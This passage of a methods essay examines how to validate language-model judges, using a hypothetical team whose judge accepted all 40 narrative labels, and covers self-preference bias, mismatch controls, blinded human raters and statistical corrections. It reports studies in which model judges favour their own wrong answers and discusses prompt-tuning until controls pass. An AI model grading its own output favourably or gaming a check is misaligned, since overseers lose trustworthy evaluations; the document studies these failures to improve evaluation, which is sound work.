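Even using the same model didn't always cause a bias. When the researchers compared GPT-4o with Llama, the scores were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). The score was slightly negative (−2.7%) when the smaller model saw only four sample answers in its prompt instead of training on thousands. The large scores therefore depend on a training step that the invented team's procedure doesn't include.

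Hiding who wrote a text probably wouldn't remove the bias. The judges did little better than guessing when asked to recognise answers from the copies they had taught, yet still favoured those answers. In a later test with GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Some of the preference therefore came from how the answers were written, which fits the earlier concern about shared framing.

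Choosing a judge from another company is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independence. One company's model may have learned from another's output, and developers rarely disclose all their training data.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

A model might prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate quality from bias, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. They looked at cases where only one of two answers was right. In mathematics, when the largest Qwen and Llama models chose their own answer, it was right at least 95% of the time, so their preference was mostly legitimate.

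The same models did much worse when they had made a mistake. When Qwen 2.5 72B had answered wrongly and the other model correctly, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. The models did this less often when they wrote out longer reasoning before the verdict.

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models as a "gold judgment". It measured bias as the difference between the win rate a judge gave its own answers and the rate the panel gave them. In a comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, the panel put Qwen 2.5 72B's win rate at 54.5%. Qwen gave itself 52.3% and Llama gave it 50.0%, so Qwen slightly underrated itself even though it rated itself higher than Llama did. Small models were much more biased. The smallest Qwen model exceeded the panel's figure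 by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for a version with 14 billion parameters.

The panel also consists of model judges, and it chose the same winner as human annotators in only 74 of 100 sampled comparisons. The overall win rates were still similar, at 66% from the panel and 63% from the annotators. Win rates, like match rates, can be similar even when many individual verdicts differ.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation for apparent self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may not be able to tell which answer is right, and might choose its own wrong answer by guessing. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favoured that answer as often as its own, self-preference couldn't be the cause.

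Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant against this baseline. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. But some large models still had a substantial bias. On factual questions, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers.

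These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies measured bias on different sets of answers. *Beyond the Surface* measured it across all answers, and large models make few mistakes. The other two studies focused on the mistakes, where large models can be very biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality, and also found that more capable models weren't reliably less biased. Having judges compare the answers on several separate dimensions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The dispute is therefore mostly about how large self-preference is and when it occurs, rather than whether it exists.

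Applying these findings to narrative matching is an inference, because the studies mostly test which of two answers a judge prefers. The invented team's judge instead sees one label and one event description and decides whether they match. It might still be more likely to accept a label it wrote, but the size of that effect is unknown. Upravitelev and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, because Gemma wrote the labels but Qwen matched more of the news labels.

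The team could measure the effect by having two models, A and B, each write 40 labels and judge all 80. For example, A might accept 98% of its own labels and 80% of B's, while B accepts 85% of A's labels and 82% of its own. Both judges accept more of A's labels, so those labels may well be better. But the gap is 18 points when A judges and only 3 when B does. That 15-point difference is evidence that at least one judge favours its own labels, although it doesn't show which.

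### A judge in its own consensus

Teams sometimes check a judge against the average of several judges. This introduces a small circularity if the average includes the judge's own score. With $n$ judges, let $s$ be one judge's score and $m$ the average of the others. The judge's distance from the full average is

$$s - \frac{s + (n-1)m}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}(s - m)$$

With five judges, a judge's measured bias is therefore only four fifths of its distance from the other judges. With two judges it is half, and with one judge it is zero, because the judge is compared only with itself.

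Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* by comparing each judge only with the other four. Five models wrote explanations of the payment risks posed by different kinds of merchant, then scored all the explanations out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the average of the other judges. If the average had included its own score, the gap would have been 0.62. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored their own work about 0.3 points below the others' average.

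These judges scored each text individually, which is closer to a matching check than choosing between two answers is. Their results suggest that self-judging can lower a score as well as raise it. But leaving a judge out of the average doesn't correct for a bias that all the judges share. Comparing the five models with each other could not have revealed that their scores were on average 0.46 points higher than those given by 26 experts from the payments industry.

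### Would a better model remove the problem?

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that when one language model confirms another's claim, nothing has been observed. They discuss AI agents, which are systems that can call on other programs as tools. An agent sends a claim to a tool that is another language model, which replies that the claim is correct. The system records this reply as an observation and uses it as a reason to accept the claim, although the second model has only commented on the first one's output.

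They present this as a theorem with three assumptions: the system treats the outputs of the agent and its tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool's result as an observation, and lets text from models influence which claims it accepts. They conclude that circular justification is unavoidable under these assumptions, even with a stronger model. They don't claim that it affects every system. A system could avoid it by separating tools that observe the world, such as sensors and databases, from tools that generate text.

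The invented team could make this mistake by recording its 40 "match" verdicts as 40 observations that a label fits. The verdicts are only observations of what the judge answered.

The argument is weaker as a general case against model judges. It treats two models as the same process because both produce text, even if different companies trained them and one reads a newspaper report that neither wrote. It also doesn't account for error rates, even though a perfect score from a strict judge is much stronger evidence than one from a lenient judge. Romanchuk and Bondar are right that a team needs outside evidence to find out which kind of judge it has.

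*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) partly tests whether changing the model helps. It evaluates systems that write long reports from news documents. A report's score is the share of key facts it covers, and each key fact is written as a question with its answers. People usually write these questions, but *DoGMaTiQ* has a language model generate them from the source documents. The paper ranks 59 systems using the generated questions and compares that ranking with one based on questions written by people.

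Ten of the 59 systems used a Llama-based program that generates its own key questions and builds its report around them. When Llama also wrote the questions used for scoring, these ten systems got highly inflated scores. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of only 0.319, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions, the correlation was 0.734.

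The researchers credit this protection to combining a different model family with questions grounded in documents. Grounding alone can't have been enough, because the Llama questions were also based on the documents. They expect that running the ten systems with Claude would produce inflated scores under Claude's questions too. If so, the protection came from keeping the two models separate, not from Claude being better. That would support Romanchuk and Bondar's view that greater capability isn't the solution, but count against treating all language models as one process.

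Claude's advantage may simply come from better questions, since the researchers found Llama's less tailored to what the user had asked for. The advantage also shrank against a ranking in which people both wrote the questions and checked the reports. Both versions had a Kendall's tau of 0.505 with that ranking, and Claude's was clearly ahead only on a variant of tau that gives more weight to the top systems (0.383 to 0.287). Switching model families is probably worth doing, but this study doesn't show that it removes circularity completely.

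### Breaking the circle

The most reliable solution is a reference that is independent of the labels. The invented team could take its event descriptions from a news agency's review of the year, written by journalists who had never seen the labels. It would also need to keep those articles out of the labelling process. A pipeline like *NTLRAG* checks its narratives against news, so comparing them with descriptions based on the same news would partly repeat a check they had already passed.

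The team should choose the descriptions, the rule for pairing them with labels, and the criterion for a match before it generates any labels. Otherwise, even if journalists wrote the descriptions, the team could choose whichever article best suits each label. Saving a dated copy would let others confirm that nothing changed.

The events should also be more recent than the training data of both the judge and the labelling model, and neither model should be able to search the web. Otherwise, the judge could use information about the reservoir failure from its training data or a web search to fill in details missing from a vague label, and then accept the label. These restrictions may leave the team with only a few months of events to use.

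Finally, the team should run the judge once and report that score, without rewriting the labels or replacing descriptions afterwards. If it wants to improve its prompts, it can use ten of the 40 pairs for development and keep the other 30 for the final test. This reduces precision only slightly, since a score of 30 out of 30 would put the lower bound on the judge's rate of yes answers at about 90%, compared with 93% for 40 out of 40. If the score is still perfect under these conditions, the procedure didn't guarantee it, although a lenient judge could have produced it.

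## What deliberately mismatched pairs would show

The easiest way to find out whether a perfect score came from a lenient judge is to give the same judge pairs that the team knows are wrong. The share of these mismatch controls that the judge accepts estimates its false match rate.

### Shuffling the pairs

The invented team can make mismatched pairs from its 40 labels and 40 event descriptions by giving each label another label's event. A random shuffle leaves one label with its own event on average, so the team has to reassign any label that keeps its own. It also has to remove new pairs that happen to be right, for instance because two labels concern the same flood. It then mixes the wrong pairs with the 40 right ones in random order, sends each pair to the judge in a separate session, and counts how many pairs the judge accepts in each group.

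The judge, the prompt and the rule for reading answers must stay the same throughout. *Topic Matching in the Wild* changed only the judge when it compared four Gemini models as yes-or-no matchers, so any difference in their scores had to come from the model. It also treated the few unparseable answers as "no match". In the invented team's check, that rule would stop a broken script from producing a perfect score.

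Suppose the judge accepts all 40 correctly matched pairs and 26 of 40 mismatched ones. Its false match rate is 65%, so it accepts correct pairs only 35 percentage points more often than mismatched ones. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the false match rate is wide, from about 48% to 79%.

The original score isn't worthless even then. The lower bound on the judge's rate of yes answers was 92.8%. If the judge accepts every right pair and 65% of wrong ones, the share of labels that fit is at least

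$$\frac{0.928 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.79$$

or 79%. With a false match rate of 79%, the top of the interval, this falls to about 66%. The team could say that most of its labels probably fit, which is a much weaker claim than 100%.

If the judge accepts none of the 40 wrong pairs, the 95% upper bound on its false match rate is still about 7%:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072$$

Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 mismatched pairs with none accepted. The team wouldn't need new texts, because 40 labels and 40 events can form 1,560 mismatched pairs. But pairs that reuse a label aren't independent, so the real bound would be somewhat higher.

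If the team judges all 1,600 combinations, right and wrong, it can also run a permutation test. A computer reassigns the events to the labels at random 10,000 times and uses the stored verdicts to count how many of the 40 pairs the judge accepts each time. The p-value measures how often a random assignment does at least as well as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that score at least 40}}{1 + 10{,}000}$$

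With a judge that accepts everything, every shuffle scores 40 and $p$ is 1. If the judge accepts 95% of wrong pairs independently, about 14% of shuffles score 40, so a real score of 40 isn't unusual. If it accepts 65%, the average shuffle scores about 26 and practically none reaches 40, which gives a $p$ of about 0.0001. A judge can therefore get a very low p-value while accepting most wrong pairs. The p-value only shows that the pairing affects the score, so the team should report the false match rate next to it.

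### From random events to near-misses

All of this assumes that the judge would reject the pipeline's own mistakes as often as it rejects shuffled pairs, which is doubtful. A pipeline is less likely to put a flood label on a teachers' strike than to identify the right flood but the wrong culprit. If the judge accepted 90% of these subtler errors, the calculation above would show only that at least 28% of the labels fit.

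The team therefore also needs harder controls. The examples below use the label "Residents blame the water company for the flooding", except the last, which uses a deliberately vague one.

| Control | Event description | What acceptance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random other event | Teachers suspended their strike after a new pay offer. | The judge accepts almost anything. |
| Another event of the same type | A harbour town flooded in November after the council left its flood gates open. | The judge matches topics, not events. |
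| Near-miss | A reservoir wall gave way in March after the army, which runs the site, had postponed repairs. | The judge ignores particulars. |
| Invented event | A canal bank burst in June after the water company ignored a diver's warning. | Shared framing is enough for a match. |
| Vague label: "People are losing faith in public services" | Each of the 40 events in turn | A match carries little information. |

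A near-miss has to change something the label specifies. Moving the reservoir failure from March to April wouldn't work, because the label gives no date and fits both versions. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), which tests judges of answers based on retrieved documents, has a model pick one value on which the answer depends, rewrite every passage that states or implies it, and remove clues to the original. The validation checks include confirming that every rewritten passage supports the new value and none still supports the old one. Without such a check, a description might blame the army in one sentence and the company's engineers in the next.

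The change also shouldn't noticeably affect the text's style or length, because a judge might then reject the altered text for being clumsy rather than wrong. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, a model rewrote scientific sentences to claim more than the evidence supported. It was instructed to make exactly one edit, keeping the same style and nearly the same length.

The posts can't have been about an invented event, so nobody needs to check whether the mismatched pair is actually correct. In the canal example, though, the label describes the made-up burst just as well as the real reservoir failure. Accepting the pair wouldn't really be the judge's error, but it would show that the label isn't specific enough.

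The vague label is an extreme case of the same problem. If the judge accepts it for 30 of the 40 events, a match provides only about 0.4 bits of information. The team can use the 1,600 verdicts to count how many events the judge accepts for each real label, and so find the labels that are nearly as vague.

The set also needs some altered pairs that the judge should accept. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses a six-level scale of damage to an answer, from a paraphrase with the same meaning, through a missing detail and a plausible wrong name, to a completely false answer. The paraphrase matters because a judge that rejects every near-miss might be rejecting any rewritten description. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), which tests evaluation methods on altered answers, acknowledges that it lacks harmless edits of this kind.

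### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

The published experiment closest to these controls comes from question answering. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 model judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate against the reference. The researchers then replaced the correct reference with a wrong one. Some replacements were random answers of the same kind, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. People checked all the swaps.

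The judge should reject a true answer when the reference is false, because the two don't match, and accept a false answer that repeats the false reference. The table shows results for four of the judges on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Judge | Mismatches accepted, random reference | Mismatches accepted, plausible reference | Matches accepted, random reference |
|---|---|---|---|
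| GPT-5 | 7% | 3% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 3% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 35% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 44% | 57% |

GPT-5 did well in every column, while Qwen 2.5 72B was much worse on science questions, where it accepted 77% of the random mismatches. More surprisingly, the first two columns show that nine of the 13 judges made more false acceptances with random references than with plausible ones, even though the random ones were expected to be easier.

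Lee and colleagues suggest that an absurd reference makes the judge rely on knowledge from its training. In one example, the reference and the candidate answer both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but the judge marked the answer wrong because the right answer was Shere Khan. A judge that ignores the reference can also wrongly accept an answer that is true but doesn't match it.

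A judge of narrative labels could do the same. Shown an accurate label about a famous election and a description of a train crash, it might accept the pair because the election was in its training data. The risk is probably smaller than in these tests, because the matching check has no question for the label to answer correctly. It is still a good reason to keep random mismatches in the set, even when they look too easy. Reliance on training data also complicates the invented event, which a judge might reject simply because it is unfamiliar. To rule that out, the team can write a matching label for the canal burst and check whether the judge accepts the pair.

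The same study supports using recent events, since judges did better on questions about facts that change quickly. Instructions helped only partly. With random references on NQ-Open, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by 37.3 points under the standard prompt, 22.5 when it was told to rely only on the reference, and 40.3 when it was asked to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning did reduce the drop for plausible references, from 13.0 points to 8.1. Most of GPT-4o's errors were rejections of real matches, so these figures are little evidence about leniency.

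There is also evidence that judges respond to the text they are given. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) studied judges that look for errors in generated text. When they gave the judges a plausible but wrong source document of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Those extra objections are mistakes when the task is to find errors, but a judge checking for a match should object when the document is the wrong one.

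Kumar and colleagues also ran judges without the source. On one benchmark, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.775 to 0.795 with the source and 0.565 to 0.587 without it, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The invented team could add the same control by leaving the event description blank, because a judge that still answers "match" can't be comparing the narrative with an event.

### Choosing among five events

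A forced-choice test prevents a lenient judge from simply accepting every pair. The judge sees one label with five events in random order, only one of them correct, and has to choose one. Guessing would score 20% on average, or eight of the 40 labels. A score of 13 or more would beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level, but that is a very low threshold for a pipeline with a reported score of 100%. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which uses a five-way test on features inside a protein-structure model, requires at least 50%.

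The test is mainly useful for diagnosing why the judge accepts mismatched pairs. Suppose it accepts 65% of shuffled pairs but picks the right event for 38 of the 40 labels. Then the labels are specific enough and the judge can match them to their events, so the problem is only that it accepts pairs too readily. A stricter prompt may fix that. If it picks the right event for only 12 labels, a stricter prompt probably won't help, because either the labels are too vague or the judge can't tell the events apart. Some of the sets should leave out the right event and offer "none of these" as an answer.

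Tests of this kind are older than model judges. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two for topic models, statistical programs that represent each topic in a collection of texts as a list of likely words. In word intrusion, people saw a topic's five most likely words and one intruder, and had to find the intruder. "Apple" is easy to find among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but with an incoherent topic people can only guess. In topic intrusion, people saw an article's title and opening with four topics, and had to find the one the model hadn't assigned to it.

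The model that usually scored best on the standard automatic measure, predicting unseen text, produced the topics that did worst with people. In one political topic, seven of eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put that word in the topic. A control can therefore fail because of a fault in the material or in the rater.

Chang and colleagues chose intruders that were unlikely in the topic but likely in another, so that people couldn't spot them just because they were rare. *Tell, Don't Show* (2025), which applied a similar test to topics in literature, required each intruder to be a leading topic of at least one other document. Shuffled events meet this condition automatically, because each is the right event for some other label.

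Researchers began giving these tests to language models in 2023. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the word-intrusion task for 300 topics. ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they often succeeded on different topics. The correlation between ChatGPT's results and people's was 0.36, compared with 0.64 between groups of people. A team that compares its judge with people should therefore compare their answers on each pair.

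Later results were closer. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used a five-way test on features inside a small language model. Each question had four text excerpts that activated a feature and one intruder that didn't. People found the intruder 65% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the 56 features correlated with theirs at 0.85. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of intruder. When all five excerpts activated the feature and the intruder differed only in how strongly, Llama 3.1 70B reached at most 51% accuracy, and in many combinations it did no better than guessing.

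*PROXANN* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) replaces spotting intruders with applying labels, which is much closer to the invented team's task. An annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a topic and writes a label for it, then scores seven more documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the label and ranks them. These seven range from typical of the topic to barely related, and one always has almost no connection with it. A rater who gives every document a 5 therefore can't reproduce the order.

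Hoyle and colleagues had both people and language models do this. When scoring single documents, five of the six models had a probability between 0.52 and 0.67 of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen person, under a test that gave the models some allowance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability was only 0.22 on one collection and 0.30 on the other. This is good evidence that a capable model can tell, to some degree, which documents a label fits. But the labels were broad categories, such as types of legislation, and applying those is easier than telling one flood from another.

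### Limits of the controls

Some near-misses are debatable. If the description is altered so that the regulator postponed the repairs, residents might still blame the water company, and a judge that accepts the pair could be right. *Can We Trust the Judges?* describes a similar problem with long answers where the altered fact is only a small part of the text. Its two evaluators had no instructions on whether to accept such answers. Other alterations in the paper made an answer contradict itself. People need to label the near-misses before the judge sees them, and the team should report the disputed ones separately instead of counting them as errors.

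Overlapping labels cause a milder version of the problem, because a shuffled pair may be nearly right. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) introduces a test for overlap in topic models, in which people try to recognise sets of words that mix two topics. If they can't, the topics aren't distinct. The team could check its labels the same way before shuffling them.

Controls also lose their value if the team keeps adjusting the prompt until the judge passes. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts, and with each one the judge wrongly accepts 10% of mismatched pairs on average. Each prompt then has about a 1.5% chance of rejecting all 40 controls by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 prompts would reject them all would be about 26%, and the team would probably choose that prompt. The team should develop the prompt on one set of controls and run the final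 test once on another.

A test with mismatched pairs should also specify in advance what counts as a pass. Kumar and colleagues did this in their own study, recording 83 specific predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they could test, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the standard they had set. Without the written record, they could easily have presented many of the near-successes as confirmations.

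No control can correct for a reference in which the team replaced or reworded event descriptions until each one suited its label. The judge would correctly accept the right pairs, and it would reject shuffled pairs more easily, because each description would share details only with its own label. The result could be 40 matches out of 40, no false matches and a perfect forced-choice score, even if half of the labels misdescribed the posts.

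## What blinded human raters would show

Mismatched pairs test how the judge handles errors the team made on purpose, but they don't show which of the 40 original labels are wrong. To find that out, people have to read the original pairs without knowing anything that might bias their answers.

### What to hide from the raters

The most important thing to hide from raters is the model's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a model's suggestions influenced 410 annotators. In the main part of the experiment, people read quotes from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Without help, the annotators chose on average 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When they could see the suggestions,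 they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display.

GPT-4 then looked much more accurate, although its labels hadn't changed. Its average F1 was 0.47 against unaided annotators and 0.79 against annotators who had seen its suggestions. The annotators also agreed with each other more. All five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without help, but 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. High agreement among people who have seen a verdict is therefore poor evidence that it is right.

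These raters were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that experts might be harder to sway. But showing the suggestions didn't save time, so the invented team has little reason to show its raters 40 "match" verdicts.

Raters also shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each label. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. Enthusiasts might therefore rate a model's labels generously, and sceptics might rate them harshly. If every label came from the model, raters could easily guess the source, so the team should mix in a few human-written labels in the same format.

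If raters know which pairs are controls, they can reject them without reading them. Their false match rate will then be low, but it won't measure how carefully they read the other pairs. The team can tell raters that some pairs are wrong but shouldn't say how many, because a rater who expects half to be wrong may try to reject half.

Raters shouldn't know what result the team wants. Someone who knows that a paper depends on a score near 100% may count borderline pairs as matches. This rules out members of the team, including co-authors like the two annotators in the study by Upravitelev and colleagues.

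### A workable design

The team could recruit six outsiders and split them into two groups of three. The first group would judge labels 1 to 20 paired with their original events, and labels 21 to 40 paired with the wrong events. The second group would do the reverse. Three people would then judge each original pair, and nobody would see the same label twice. Otherwise, a rater who saw the flood label with both the reservoir failure and a harbour flood could work out that at least one pair was wrong.

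The wrong pairs should include shuffled events and near-misses. Each rater would work alone and see the pairs in a different random order. Unaided annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment took about 54 seconds per quote. At that speed, a rater would need about 36 minutes for 40 pairs.

Raters need the same written criterion that the judge received, ideally a strict one, along with a few worked examples of both answers.

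Narrow questions seem to help people agree. In *T5Score*, Trainin and Abend (2024) had annotators rate topics that GPT-3.5 had written for collections of Holocaust survivors' testimonies. They asked how clearly each topic conveyed a theme, how relevant it was to a testimony, and how much two topics overlapped, instead of asking for an overall rating of quality. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.66, 0.67 and 0.78 respectively, compared with about 0.38 to 0.40 when raters in the *NTLRAG* study scored the general usefulness of narratives. The texts and the raters' training also differed, so the questions may explain only part of the gap. Still, separate questions about the actor, place and cause would probably help human raters as well as the judge.

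Raters also need a "cannot tell" option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates three reasons ratings vary: people interpret the task differently, their attention lapses, or they have to pick one answer when several seem reasonable. If raters could answer only "yes" or "no", the team couldn't distinguish a confident "yes" from a reluctant one.

The team has to decide in advance how to count "cannot tell" answers. Suppose the raters accept 27 of the 40 original pairs, reject nine and can't tell for four. The match rate is 67.5% if "cannot tell" counts as a rejection, but 75% if the team leaves those four pairs out. Reporting all three counts lets readers calculate either rate.

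The raters may discuss difficult pairs afterwards, but the team should keep their original answers. In one batch of the coffee-ordering conversations that Zhang and colleagues studied, a first review flagged 147 suspected problems. A second check tried to refute each one, and it confirmed 85 and rejected 22. Reporting only the 85 would have hidden how often the two stages disagreed.

### Blinded checks in practice

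A study of AI-written fiction, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), comes close to this design. A language model marked the main events in each story. The researchers then mixed 270 of these passages, taken from 30 stories, with 138 control passages that the model hadn't marked. Three annotators saw each passage highlighted in its story and decided whether it was a main event, without knowing whether the model had marked it.

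| Passages | Number | Majority answered yes | Share of all answers that were yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events marked by the model | 270 | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Easy controls, such as background description | 61 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Hard controls, such as minor actions | 77 | 28.6% | 31.2% |

The 91.9% is credible because the same three annotators rejected nearly all the easy controls. Without the controls, it could have come from annotators who accepted almost anything. The 28.6% is harder to interpret. The researchers chose the hard controls because they didn't clearly qualify as main events, so some of those the annotators accepted may be main events that the model missed.

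All three annotators accepted 175 of the model's 270 events, so the acceptance rate is 65% if the researchers require unanimity. With the same answers, the rate is 85% if they average them and 92% if they take a majority. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.543, so the annotators often disagreed. Such disagreement is a good reason to publish every rater's answer for every item.

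A blinded check can also produce a believable perfect score. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, used Gemma 4 to sort posts from the social network Bluesky into five categories, three of them about international conflicts. One annotator who knew the conflicts well then classified 239 posts without seeing the model's labels. The annotator agreed with all 52 labels in the Israel–Palestine category, but with only 33 of 38 in the Iran–United States–Israel category. Those five disagreements are evidence that the annotator wasn't just accepting everything.

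The researchers sampled posts separately from each of the model's categories, because a random sample of all posts would have contained few about the conflicts. The average precision across the five categories was 95.4%. To estimate accuracy for the whole collection, they weighted each category's result by its share of all posts, which gave 97.1%. This method is better at finding posts that the model wrongly put in a small category than posts it wrongly left out. Only one of the 39 sampled "Non-Political" posts was wrong, but that category is very large, so the model could have missed many posts about the conflicts even at a similar error rate. Because the study used a single annotator, it also can't show how often another expert would have disagreed.

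The invented team can't sample pairs from both verdicts, because its judge accepted every pair. Raters can only check accepted pairs, which measures the judge's precision. Since no pairs were rejected, that precision equals the true fit rate.

The choice of agreement statistic can decide whether a judge passes. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, examined situation reports, the updates that humanitarian organisations publish during disasters. Four model judges decided whether each of 15 kinds of information was present, partly present or absent. Kumar rated 100 items the same way without seeing the judges' verdicts. The study plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't name the statistic.

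| Judge | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.910 | 0.799 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.856 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.828 | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.790 | 0.592 |
| A judge that always answers "present" | 0.720 | 0 |

All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only Gemini passed on kappa. The last row is calculated from Kumar's answers, 72 of which were "present". A judge that ignored the reports would also have passed on raw agreement.

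Luna's kappa was 0.762 on items from reports written by professionals, but only 0.470 on items from model-written ones. Each figure comes from about 50 items, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a judge that does well on human-written labels may not do as well on a model's. Kumar was the only rater and had also approved the 15 categories. The paper acknowledges that this may have made agreement look higher than it would with independent practitioners.

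### Why a perfect score can't be corrected afterwards

A team that knows its judge's error rates might hope to correct the score without asking anyone to read the original pairs. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, rearranges the match-rate equation:

$$\text{corrected fit rate} = \frac{\text{match rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1}{\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1}$$

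The formula can work well for scores in the middle of the range. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it on a model's verdicts about whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On pairs with known answers, the model had accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). With these rates, the formula gives a possible answer only for match rates between 3.2% and 87.1%. Lower match rates give a negative result, which the researchers set to zero, and higher ones give a result above 100%.

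A perfect score is above the range for any judge that sometimes rejects right pairs. If the judge has a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25, the corrected fit rate is

$$\frac{1 + 0.25 - 1}{0.96 + 0.25 - 1} = \frac{0.25}{0.21} \approx 1.19$$

or 119% of the labels, which is impossible.

Assuming that the judge accepts every right pair doesn't help, because the top and bottom of the fraction then both equal the true negative rate. The result is 100% however lenient the judge is, unless it also accepts every wrong pair, which makes the fraction zero divided by zero.

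In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval and cut off any part above 100%. Suppose the invented team had estimated the two rates from a sample in which the judge accepted 48 of 50 right pairs and rejected 10 of 40 wrong pairs. The paper's method would give an interval from about 63% to 100%. That would rule out very poor labels, but more than a third of the labels could still be wrong.

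*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines a different correction, called PPI++. It starts with the share of a sample that people accepted, then adjusts for any difference between the judge's match rate on the full set and on that sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate in sample} + \lambda \times (\text{match rate in full set} - \text{match rate in sample})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how useful the judge's verdicts are. If the judge accepts everything, both match rates are 100%, so their difference is zero and the estimate equals the one from the human ratings alone.

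Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in reverse, where their automatic gate flagged no defects, so no correction could recover the true number of defects. The regression that Jain and colleagues used to correct for lenient judges doesn't avoid the problem, because it needed human labels to work well.

### What 27 out of 40 would mean

The simplest solution is to use the human answers directly. If a majority of the blinded raters accept 27 of the 40 original pairs, the estimated fit rate is 67.5%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 80%. This interval is narrower than the one from the correction, and it doesn't depend on the judge's error rates. It is still wide, and narrowing it to about five percentage points on either side would take nearly 340 pairs.

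The result would also be informative about the judge, which accepted all 13 of the pairs that people didn't. If those 13 really are wrong, the team can say with 95% confidence that the judge accepts at least 79% of the pipeline's errors:

$$0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.79$$

This would be better evidence of its leniency than any artificial control, because these are the errors that the pipeline actually makes.

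The controls allow the team to check the raters as well. Suppose their majority verdicts also accept four of the 40 wrong pairs, a false match rate of 10%. The standard correction works here because the raters' score isn't at the limit. If they accept every right pair, the corrected fit rate is

$$\frac{0.675 + 0.9 - 1}{1 + 0.9 - 1} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%, only slightly below the original estimate. If the raters instead accepted 20 of the 40 wrong pairs, the team would need a clearer criterion or more careful raters.

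### When people disagree

Supporters of model judges can reply that people disagree too, and that some models agree with the human consensus more closely than people agree with each other.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on ratings of software documentation. In one set, six people scored 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, on how well they explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, their scores differed by at least two points out of four. For that half, agreement (alpha) was 0.63 between GPT-4 and the median human score, but only 0.40 among the people themselves.

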